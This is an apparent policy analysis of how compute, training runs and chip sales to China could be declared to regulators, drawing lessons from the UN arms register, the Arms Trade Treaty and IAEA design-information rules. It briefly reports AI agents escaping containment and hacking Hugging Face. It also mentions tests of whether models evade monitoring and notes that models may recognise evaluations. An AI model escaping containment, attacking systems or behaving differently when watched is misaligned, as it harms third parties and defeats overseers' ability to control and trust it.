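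Legislators could lower the American threshold, but smaller runs are harder to detect through compute accounting. A run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would take a cluster of 100,000 H100s about three weeks at 40 percent utilisation, or less than 6 percent of the cluster's work for a year. backslashN (2026) drew the same conclusion about international agreements that rely on watching large clusters, arguing in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

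### Could an outsider have caught a false figure?

In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, explained how Anthropic's disclosure had changed his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained them with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His new assumptions reduce that to about a quarter.

| | Earlier guess | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
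| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute, by the parameter method | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov also changed his assumptions about the number format and how efficiently the chips run, so that the new figures would still fit the profit he thinks Anthropic makes on each answer. He could do this because Anthropic keeps all these inputs private. The public evidence could fit either a model well above the American threshold or one below it.

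Nesov made his estimate after Anthropic disclosed its figure, so the estimate could not test the disclosure. If Anthropic had given a false figure, he could have adjusted the same assumptions and found it plausible. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes outside experts will keep declarations honest.

The disclosure would also make a poor declaration. It gives an upper limit for "most" models without naming them, whereas a regulator would need a figure for each model. Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded that limit. According to backslashN, Anthropic did clarify that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns tasks such as writing code by trial and error.

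A regulator with the training logs and chip records could still check a training figure, even though Nesov could not. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for giving somebody that access instead of publishing a number that readers must take on trust.

### A different number with the same trouble

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed in November that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR who thought loss a much better basis for limits than compute, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

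Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss barely changes. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the essay, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
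|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Loss is also hard to define. Each company measures it on its own text and in its own units, as Faisal explains, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 0.90 with a figure from Anthropic. A developer could raise or lower its declared loss by choosing different text. To check the number, a regulator would have to supply the text, keep it out of the training data and watch the measurement.

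### Order books and trade secrets

Neuffer objected that the September amendment would force sellers to publish prices and customers' names. He also raised antitrust concerns, because competitors who can see one another's prices may find it easier to keep them high. Brookings added that foreign chipmakers, which would publish nothing, could use the American notices in their negotiations.

The November bill leaves most of these details to private requests from Commerce, so Brookings' criticism of compelled disclosure applies mainly to the announcement that a sale is planned.

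Filing declarations privately protects a company from its rivals better than from politicians. American export law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but it lets congressional committees obtain them. The names of Chinese buyers became public this way in November 2026. A seller therefore has a reason to be less frank about its customers.

Another option is to let an independent auditor see everything and report only the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work in practice. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff, and METR published its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended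 on the redacted material.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because a regulator worried about fast progress shouldn't want to publish details that would speed it up.

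The regulator can receive more detail than the public, however. A report that California's government published on 16 November 2026 recommends that licensed auditors give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If chip declarations worked the same way, an accountant would read the whole order book, Commerce would receive the list of late American orders, and the public would learn only the total.

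| Arrangement | Who sees the sensitive details | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice (September amendment) | Everyone | Competitors can use them |
| Private filing (November bill) | Commerce, if it asks | Officials must know what to ask for |
| Audit with company redactions | The auditor | Nobody else can check the conclusions |
| Audit with full report to regulator | The auditor and the regulator | The auditor may depend on the company for work |

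A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The same state report suggests that officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. California has already passed rules on auditor independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. But the laws don't require any developer to have an audit.

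Some companies also need less secrecy than they once insisted on. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

### Burden and false comfort

Every certificate costs money to prepare, so the total cost depends heavily on how many sales need one. Neuffer complained that the September version would reach chips for games consoles and extend controls to more than 140 additional countries. By Brookings' count, certification under the November bill covers sales to about two dozen countries. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* still expects extra paperwork for customers who already face long waits.

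The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that most advanced chips go to a few giant cloud companies, while start-ups and universities mostly can't afford to buy them. Companies that can't afford chips don't order them, so the seller could certify, truthfully and with perfect records, that it had no American backlog. Congress would learn nothing about whether start-ups could get computing power.

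Exact dates can be just as uninformative if nobody can check them. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks or more, from that month to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone outside the company would know, since nobody outside saw the original date or will see the run begin. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A regulator could make such an announcement checkable by having developers file the planned date in advance and comparing it with the log of the first training job.

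A narrow reporting rule can leave out an event that people expect it to cover. In 2026 AI agents made by OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. An official who relied on mandatory reports would not have received one about this incident.

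Critics can fairly cite this as an example of false comfort, but it's weak evidence for requiring less detail. To fix the problem, the November state report proposes wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours, instead of 15 days, for critical incidents.

### Testing models or supervising companies

If compute is too poor a measure of what a model can do, regulators could test the model. Kaplan favours a capability score taken after training, together with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors based inside the companies. Tests measure what regulators care about, but they come after training, and IT之家 reports Kaplan's warning that models are increasingly aware of being evaluated, which complicates the results.

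Testing also requires declarations. The developer has to identify the version it submitted and confirm that customers get the same one. It has to state which tools the model had and how much computation it could use on each answer, since both affect the score. Above all, it has to list every model it has, because nobody can test a model left off the list. The system with the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve is used internally and has not been released, so a regulator who tested only released products would have missed it. The rule for which models to list might well use a compute threshold.

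Regulators could instead supervise companies as a whole. California already does this in part. SB 53 places its fullest duties on developers that pass the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Auditors check revenue every year, so it is far easier to verify than training compute. But a revenue test would miss a new laboratory with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into effect, treats which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California still has to make.

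A company's total computing capacity would be a better test for such a laboratory. The company would have to declare the chips it owns and rents, including those held by subsidiaries, but nobody would need to decide which computations belonged to which model. The regulator could then ask how the company divides its capacity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents.

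Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a version of declarations that keeps most details private. Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, auditors would check the log, and the public would see only the share of compute used for each kind of work. In their illustration, research on making models more capable takes 66 percent of a company's compute normally and 20 percent when the company has agreed to slow down. They think the basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 percent.

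An error that size hardly matters when checking whether a company has gone from 66 percent to 20 percent, but it could hide the training of an undeclared model. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 6 percent of a year's computation is about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Nesov's new estimate for Claude Opus 4.

Supervising companies also raises the problem of wording again. The California report recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips running AI agents that write training code, and 50 engineers who approve each change. It could report 1,000 chips, because agents write the code, or none, because a person makes every decision.

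## What arms and nuclear declarations show about wording

Governments have declared arms sales and nuclear plants to international bodies for decades, under definitions that diplomats negotiated word by word. Their record is evidence on whether regulators learn more when definitions are better, or whether declarants just report what the wording requires and leave out the rest. On the whole, precise wording has made it easier to show that a declaration was wrong or late, but these faults were usually discovered through records that came from someone other than the declarant.

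### What counts as an arms transfer

The General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and invites every government to use it to report yearly exports and imports of seven kinds of major weapon, from battle tanks to missiles. The United Nations (2001) explains in a booklet that a transfer involves both physical movement into or out of a country and "the transfer of title to and control over the equipment".

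When a weapon's location and ownership don't change together, countries report a transfer only if the ownership changes. If country A ships 20 tanks to its own battalion in country B, it reports nothing, because it still owns and controls them. If it sells those tanks to B when the battalion goes home, both countries report a transfer, although the tanks haven't moved. They also report a transfer if A sells B tanks that it was only storing there.

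Orders don't count at all. A country that has signed for 200 fighter aircraft and received none can truthfully report no imports.

The definition also leaves each government to decide when a transfer takes effect. Britain counts a transfer once the importing country has title and control, as the minister Chalker (1996) told the House of Lords. Belgium uses departure from the exporter's territory and arrival in the importer's, according to a note in its return for 2010 (United Nations, 2012). If Belgium takes title to a British armoured vehicle at the factory in December and the vehicle arrives in January, Britain will report an export for the first year and Belgium an import for the second, and both will be correct.

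The form for the UN Register of Conventional Arms lets governments state the criterion they use for a transfer, which a UN expert group found helpful (United Nations, 2003). A reader who knows both governments' criteria can explain why a vehicle is missing from one of their declarations. A chip regulator could do the same with little effort by requiring each seller to state which event it treats as a sale.

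### Authorised or actual exports

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its members to report every year on "authorized or actual exports and imports" (Article 13(3), quoted in Stohl and Bramlett 2025, *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*). A government can therefore count either the weapons it has licensed for export or those that have left the country, and the standard form has a box for saying which.

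Stohl and Bramlett found 22 countries that publicly reported exports of major weapons for 2024.

| What the country reported | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Actual exports | 12 |
| Authorised exports | 4 |
| A mixture | 3 |
| Did not say | 3 |

Belgium reported both actual and authorised transfers, but its return is easy to read because it marks every entry as one or the other. Denmark mixed the two in a single category, armoured vehicles, and gave a separate number for each. Britain said its data included both but didn't identify which entries were which, so readers can't tell from its return how many weapons left the country.

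Under the UN Register, by contrast, governments are supposed to report only actual transfers, but another expert group noted that some submit licence data anyway (United Nations, 2016). For example, SIPRI (2015), a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, found that Britain reported exporting 8 Typhoon combat aircraft in 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported delivering 11 to Saudi Arabia. The government explained that it reports a yearly average based on licences that last several years.

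Britain had told Parliament that it used a test of title and control, which an average of licences can't satisfy. Its officials presumably already had licence records but would have had to ask the company for delivery figures. A regulator should therefore find out which records declarants keep before it settles on a definition, because declarants may go on counting what they have always counted.

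The box on the treaty's form seems to help. Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the treaty's members in August that more of them had separated authorised from actual transfers in their 2024 reports than in the previous year's. But by its count, only 23 percent of members had filed a report detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent.

### Two records of the same trade

Because exporters and importers both report to the Register, researchers can compare their accounts. SIPRI did this for 2014, and Wezeman (2019) repeated it for 2017 in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, looking at single entries from each side.

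| | Cases to compare | Matched | Did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers in 2014 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Export entries for 2017 | 81 | 20 | 61 |
| Import entries for 2017 | 53 | 20 | 33 |

The 2017 results are not clearly better, because Wezeman counted numbers within 25 percent of each other as a match, while SIPRI required exact agreement. In 39 of the 45 failures for 2014, one of the two governments hadn't mentioned the transfer.

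Some of the mismatches come from differing definitions. The United States doesn't report weapons it leases or lends, because it still owns them, but the recipients often report them as imports. The 2003 expert group thought the lack of a common definition of "transfer" could be an important cause of such mismatches.

Carelessness seems to explain other discrepancies. The United States reported delivering 20 F-16 aircraft to Egypt in 2013, when it had delivered 8 from an order for 20. Somebody may have entered the number ordered instead of the number delivered. For 2014 it left out F-16s that it had handed over to Iraq but that flew there only in 2015, and it included patrol aircraft for Pakistan that were probably still in America for upgrades. Leaving out the F-16s makes sense if a transfer happens when the aircraft move, while including the patrol aircraft makes sense if it happens when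 ownership changes. A single agreed definition would have shown that one of these choices was an error.

Comparing returns can also reveal what one side withheld. Australia entered "Not declared" for the number of missiles and launchers it imported from the United States in 2017, but the American return gave the number as four. The method fails when neither side reports the transfer. Russia delivered at least four tanks to Belarus that year, and neither country reported it, although the transfer was public knowledge. Wezeman lists an agreement between exporter and importer as one possible reason for such omissions.

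The 2003 group recommended that governments consult each other before filing, to prevent mismatches. This would remove honest differences, but it would also let two parties agree on the same wrong number. A chip regulator should collect the seller's and buyer's figures separately and ask about differences afterwards. It should also compare them order by order, since totals can be close even when the individual entries disagree. In the small arms trade, for instance, Eastern Europe's share of European imports in 2024 was 52 percent in importers' records and 55 percent in exporters' records, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Global update*.

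This works only if both parties file. In 153 of the 306 export entries for 2017, the named buyer had submitted no return. For that year, 48 of the UN's 193 members (25 percent) reported to the voluntary Register, compared with 61 percent of the countries that had to report under the treaty. The legal duty probably explains some of this difference, though countries that join an arms treaty may be more willing to report anyway. The ATT Secretariat recorded in 2026 that governments had restricted 31 percent of the treaty reports to other treaty members, so outsiders cannot use those reports.

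Britain supports the Arms Trade Treaty but has read its clear reporting duty narrowly. Article 13(3) provides that each member "shall submit" a report covering exports and imports. Yet the Foreign Office minister Duncan (2019), in *Arms Trade*, a written answer to Parliament, argued that countries have no obligation to report imports because the treaty encourages them to record imports but doesn't oblige them to. That argument relies on a different clause, on record-keeping. If other importers claimed the same exemption, nobody could check exporters' figures against theirs.

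### "No new licences" for the war in Yemen

On 20 June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against the way Britain had licensed arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which was fighting in Yemen. The government undertook to the court not to grant new licences for arms and military equipment "for possible use in the conflict in Yemen". It gave Parliament a wider promise that also covered Saudi Arabia's coalition partners.

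Both promises were about new licences, so companies could keep delivering under the licences they already had. Some of these were open licences, which allow repeated shipments and usually set no limit on quantity. Anyone who took "no new licences" to mean "no more weapons" was mistaken, although the government hadn't said anything false. In September, an MP asked when the government would suspend existing exports as well as future ones. The reply from the trade secretary, Elizabeth Truss, was about errors in the licensing procedure (UK Parliament, 2019).

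By then the government had broken even its narrow undertaking to the court. Truss (2019), in *Arms and Military Equipment Exports to Saudi Arabia*, listed three licences that breached it, all involving the Saudi land forces.

| Goods | Licence issued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One air cooler worth £200, for a military vehicle | 26 June | Shipped |
| 260 radio spares worth £435,450 | 29 July | 180 shipped; licence then revoked |
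| Return and repair of equipment that jams roadside bombs | 13 August | Never used; revoked |

The British embassy in Riyadh had told the Foreign Office on 18 June that some Saudi land forces were in Yemen. The Foreign Office didn't pass this on to the trade department, which issued the first licence eight days later. Better drafting would not have prevented this, because the trade department lacked the information it needed to judge whether goods might be used in Yemen. Truss responded with checklists, a weekly meeting of senior officials from three departments, and approval by ministers. A chip company has the same problem if its export manager certifies that no American order is late but only the sales desk knows which orders are late.

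The wording did help officials to find the breaches afterwards. Every licence has a number and a date of issue, so the department could list all those it had granted for Saudi Arabia and its partners since 20 June and review each one. Officials found the third licence in that review. If the government had promised only to "exercise restraint" in arming Saudi Arabia, they would have had no list to review.

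When the officials examined the coalition's membership, they also found an open licence from 2016 for F-16 fuel gauges, which had expired on 5 August 2019 and which the department had extended on 28 August. Truss treated the extension as a breach of the promise to Parliament because the licence covered Jordan, a coalition partner, although the government could have argued that an extension isn't a new licence. So declarants don't always choose the reading that suits them, though this one was already answering to a court and an angry House of Commons. A careful drafter would still state whether "new" includes extensions, renewals and amendments.

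Under the radio licence, an official could truthfully report 260 items by counting authorised exports or 180 by counting actual exports. The gap between the two counts is far larger for the American chips approved for Chinese buyers.

### Licences without a value and weapons in storage

Open licences also distorted the figures for British exports to Israel. A standard licence states a quantity and a value, which the government can add up. An open licence normally has no total value, so it adds nothing to the published sum, however much a company ships. The values the government published in 2024 and 2025 therefore covered only standard licences.

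For 2023 the total was about £18 million, and ministers cited such figures as evidence that the trade was small. The total left out British parts for the F-35 fighter, which companies send under an open licence to a common pool that supplies every country flying the aircraft, including Israel. When the government suspended about 30 licences in September 2024, it continued to allow parts to enter that pool.

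The notes to the statistics explain that open licences have no value attached, but people who quote the total can easily leave that out. It would be better to publish separate figures for the value of standard licences and the value of what companies actually shipped under open ones. Similarly, a chip regulator that only added up licensed quantities would miss everything that sellers may export without an individual licence.

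In Canadian parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness confirmed that weapons "have been purchased", but they hadn't reached their users. The equipment was in storage in Oman and Montreal and would stay there until agreements with the end users were in place.

The manufacturer could presumably call those weapons sold, while Canada could say it had supplied none. The crates in Oman may also have crossed a border, but a government that stores its own weapons abroad hasn't transferred them under the Register's test. In such a case, a declaration has to name both parties to each step, because the same crate can be both "sold by the manufacturer to Canada" and "not yet delivered by Canada to the end user".

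### When a country must declare a planned nuclear plant

Most countries have an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that requires them to declare their nuclear material and send the agency design information about any new nuclear facility. Code 3.1, a clause in the agreement's subsidiary arrangements, sets the deadline for sending the design information.

Under the 1976 wording, a country normally had to send the information at least 180 days before the facility was due to first receive nuclear material. Inspectors can verify that event because they can see and measure the material. But the rule let a government spend years building a plant without telling anyone. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the agency's board revised the clause in 1992. A country now has to send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises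 construction, whichever comes first.

Both versions have applied to Iran. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran was still under the 1976 wording and no nuclear material was due to enter the plant within 180 days, so it did not yet have to declare it. Iran accepted the revised wording in February 2003. In March 2007 it told the agency that it was suspending the revision and returning to the old text. The agency answered that a country can't change its subsidiary arrangements on its own.

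### The dispute over Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew about the site, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials believed Iran had written because it had learned the plant was no longer secret.

Iran planned to start operating the plant in 2011. Whether its letter was early or late depended entirely on which wording applied.

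| Wording | Event that sets the deadline | When the declaration was due |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 180 days before nuclear material is due | July 2010 at the earliest, if no material was due before 2011 |
| 1992 | Decision to build, or authorisation | Between July and December 2007 on Iran's account; possibly 2006 or earlier |

The letter was therefore at least nine months early under the old text and at least 20 months late under the new one.

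IAEA inspectors visited in October 2009. The agency reported that November that the plant was in an advanced stage of construction, with space for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed, and that it matched the design information Iran had by then supplied. Iran told the inspectors that its nuclear organisation had received the site in the second half of 2007, as a backup in case Natanz was attacked. The agency had satellite images indicating construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and some governments alleged that design work had begun in 2006.

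The difference between 2006 and late 2007 matters because Iran renounced the revised wording in between. If Iran decided to build the plant in 2006, it broke a rule it accepted at the time, but if it decided in late 2007, it could at least argue that the old rule applied. Satellite images couldn't show when Iran made the decision, since a tunnel can have many uses and Iran maintained that the site had first served a different purpose. The 1992 revision gave inspectors earlier notice in principle, but it replaced an event they could observe with a decision recorded in internal files. A rule could reduce the problem by naming several events, such as the approval of a budget, the first equipment contract and the first excavation, and setting the deadline by whichever comes first.

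The agency concluded that Iran's failure to give notice before September 2009 was inconsistent with its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements. This was a narrower finding than a breach of the main safeguards agreement. Earlier that year, in a related dispute about the design of a reactor, the agency's legal adviser had told the board that it was difficult to call use of the old wording a breach of that agreement, because the agency had accepted the wording for many years. Important definitions should therefore be in the binding rule itself, so that a declarant can't treat them as optional.

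Iran hid a similar plant under each wording, Natanz under the original and Fordow under the revision. Outsiders knew about both plants before Iran declared them, so the revision didn't get the agency an early declaration. It did change Iran's legal position. Iran could defend its silence about the construction of Natanz by pointing to the rule, whereas at Fordow it first had to claim that a different rule applied.

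Two cases from one secretive government can't show how the revision affected other countries. In later reports the IAEA said that, among countries with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement, only Iran wasn't implementing the revised clause. The others presumably declare plants earlier than they once had to, which attracts no attention. With better wording, regulators may well learn more from cooperative declarants but get little more from one determined to hide something.

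The inspectors confirmed that Iran's declaration about Fordow was correct, but their visit could not show that Iran's list of plants was complete. The agency wrote that the late declaration had reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared facilities.

### Where chips and models are different

A second party's records, dated events and site visits exposed most of these discrepancies. All three apply better to chips than to models.

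| Check | Chips | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Second party's records | The buyer can file its own return, if a regulator can reach it | Only recipients that somebody knows about can file |
| Dated event | A signed delivery note | An entry in the developer's own logs |
| Inspection | Inspectors can count chips in a building | Inspectors can't show that no other copy exists |

Chip sellers have more reason to report accurately than governments reporting to the UN Register do. An earlier expert group pointed out in 2000 that the Register was meant to build confidence between countries and was not a control mechanism. Nobody is responsible for contacting both governments when their figures differ, and nobody can fine them. An export authority, by contrast, can demand a chip seller's order book, refuse its next licence and impose a penalty. The low matching rates in the arms trade are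 therefore a poor guide to how often chip declarations will match, provided that the authority compares sellers' declarations with buyers'. The authority has less power over buyers abroad, which may be shell companies that close after one purchase.

The test of title and control doesn't suit rented computing power. The nearest equivalent in the arms trade is a leased fighter aircraft, which the borrower flies while the lender still owns it. Renting chips separates use from ownership even further, since the customer may never enter the country where the chips are. Under the Register's definition, this wouldn't count as a transfer, even if the customer used every chip in the building. A rule about access needs its own reportable event, such as the moment when a customer's account can first run jobs.

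Notice periods are also harder to set for training runs than for enrichment plants. An enrichment plant takes years to build, and satellites can photograph the construction. A developer can finish a training run in 60 days, in a data centre that looks the same from above whatever its chips are doing. If notice is due 180 days before the start, the deadline might pass before anyone has planned the run. If it is due when the developer decides on the run, it might arrive only days before the start. The EU's notification rule for training runs has the same problem.

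Models differ most from arms and nuclear material because a developer that transfers a model's weights still has its own copy. A country that exports 20 tanks has 20 fewer, and an enrichment plant that ships uranium has less left, so an inspector who counts what remains can tell that something has gone. With a model, the developer and the recipient could file returns that agree in every detail while a third company held a copy that neither had mentioned.

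## When a chip counts as sold: the H200 sales to China

Defensible totals for the H200 chips that Chinese companies have bought from Nvidia run from a few tens of thousands to more than 2 million. The two truthful totals for Britain's radio licence were much closer together. The H200 trade is a good case for testing which event should count as a sale, because outsiders know more about it than about most chip sales. Nvidia reports to investors, a congressional committee has published licensing records, and people close to the deals have talked to reporters.

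### A year of orders and few deliveries

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Some Chinese universities and laboratories already had H200s from unofficial dealers, as SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China* reported.

The US and Chinese governments both had to agree before an H200 could be sold to mainland China. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to fill the first orders from stock, but that Beijing had not yet approved any purchases. By the end of December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered about three times as many H200s as Nvidia had in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian account of a later Reuters story. In May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had US clearance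 to buy the chips, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

ByteDance and Tencent took the first H200 deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By then, Beijing was licensing imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland.

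In early November, a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, reported that many of the H200s were in Hong Kong. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia announced its sales for the quarter to 25 October and said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The company had given a smaller sales figure for the previous quarter in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

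| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | 40,000 to 80,000 | Chips Nvidia planned to ship by mid-February | Reuters, from unnamed sources |
| End of December 2025 | More than 2 million | Chips Chinese companies had ordered | ServerNews, from Reuters |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Chips in American licence applications, Nvidia and AMD together | Hindustan Times, from a House committee |
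| December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868, of which at most about 655,000 from Nvidia | Chips in approved American licences | Hindustan Times, from the same committee |
| 14 July 2026 | A "very small quantity" | Chips that had reached mainland China or Hong Kong | Quaggin, from a Commerce official |
| July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | Chips Beijing might let companies buy | CNA, from The Information |
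| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Under 1% of $89 billion, so under $890 million | H200 products shipped to "customers based in China" | Nvidia |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Licensed products of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, sold to China | Republic World, from Nvidia's earnings call |
| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 | Chips in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland | CNA, from two unnamed sources |
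| Early November 2026 | About 10,000 each | Chips that "several major" Chinese internet companies had obtained | CNA, from one unnamed source |

Both of Nvidia's sales figures are in dollars. The unit counts come from government records or unnamed sources. The delivery figure is especially imprecise because CNA's source didn't name the companies or say how many there were. If "several" means three to five, they have 30,000 to 50,000 chips between them.

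The licence figure may now be too low. The committee's data stop in May, and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers were getting licences. James puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, while the committee's records show 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

### Six answers to one question

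The dollar figures give only a rough count of chips. ServerNews puts the price of an H200 at about $27,000, varying with the size and terms of the order. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 chips, and the sales in the July quarter add at most 33,000. But the licences also cover the weaker H20, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes. Nvidia hasn't said how the October figure divides between the two chips, so Financial Express warns against treating the whole sum as H200 revenue.

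With that caution, "How many H200s has China bought?" has at least six answers.

| Answer | Event that makes the sale | Record that would settle the number |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million | A Chinese company orders the chips | Purchase orders and Nvidia's written acceptances |
| About 655,000 | Washington licenses the export | Numbered licences, including any issued since May |
| More than 600,000 | The chips leave for Hong Kong or the mainland | American export filings |
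| Fewer than 200,000 | Beijing permits the purchase | Chinese import permits |
| Roughly 90,000 to 120,000 | Nvidia records the revenue | Invoices and ledger entries, by chip model |
| Perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 | Buyers receive the chips on the mainland | Mainland customs entries and signed delivery receipts |

None of these answers includes chips that came by unofficial routes. CNA's sources said intermediaries had brought in small quantities but gave no number. Prices suggest H200s were still scarce on the mainland. By the end of October, an eight-chip server there cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier.

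Which figure a regulator should use depends on its purpose. An official who wants to know how much computing power Chinese developers have gained should use the delivery figure, and then find out how many of those chips are running. An official protecting American buyers should worry about the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because American companies can't use them while they are there. Revenue matters most to an investor. If a form requires only the number of "H200s sold to China", the seller can choose which of these figures to report.

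### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong?

At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $16.2 billion. Nvidia's reported licensed sales to China over the two quarters come to at most $3.3 billion, about a fifth of that. If the report about Hong Kong is right, Nvidia can't have recorded most of those chips as licensed sales to China.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owns the chips, since a buyer has little reason to pay for chips it can't import. Nvidia might instead have sold them to a distributor or server maker and recorded the revenue under another country. Some could have arrived after the quarter closed on 25 October, though half a million in under two weeks seems unlikely. The two sources may also have the number wrong.

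The timing is odd as well. According to Commerce, very few chips had reached even Hong Kong by mid-July, so nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived in less than four months. Nvidia could have supplied them from stock, since ServerNews reported that the company had about 700,000 H200s in December, including 100,000 in combined processor units. But the committee's licence records, published in November, still listed the approved orders as "not shipped". Either that label was months old, or somebody was using "shipped" to mean "delivered to the mainland".

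Because of Hong Kong's double status, American officials could describe a crate of H200s there as exported to China while Chinese customs officers describe it as not yet imported. If control of the chips hasn't passed to a customer, Nvidia's accountants would count them as unsold.

The US government could check part of this from its own duty receipts. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described terms under which the chips go from the factory in Taiwan to the United States for inspection, incur a 25 percent duty there and then go on to China. At a price of $27,000, the duty is $6,750 per chip, or about $4 billion on 600,000 chips, compared with $600 million on the October quarter's sales. Customs may value a chip below its sale price, but the two totals are far enough apart that the receipts would still show which was closer.

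Ownership should also become clear inside Nvidia. If the company still owns the chips, they belong in its inventory. Auditors normally attend stock counts around the end of the financial year, which for Nvidia is 31 January 2027.

### "No longer shipping"

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* replaced "shipping" with "selling" and extended the claim to AI chips in general. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, used both "shipped" and "sold" for the same $2.4 billion.

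A company can stop shipping chips and still sell them. If Nvidia owns the chips in Hong Kong, it could sell all 600,000 without moving any, by handing over the warehouse receipts. It could also stop selling but still ship chips that customers had already paid for.

Kress's sentence leaves several other things open:

- when the last shipment left, why Nvidia stopped, and whether it will start again;
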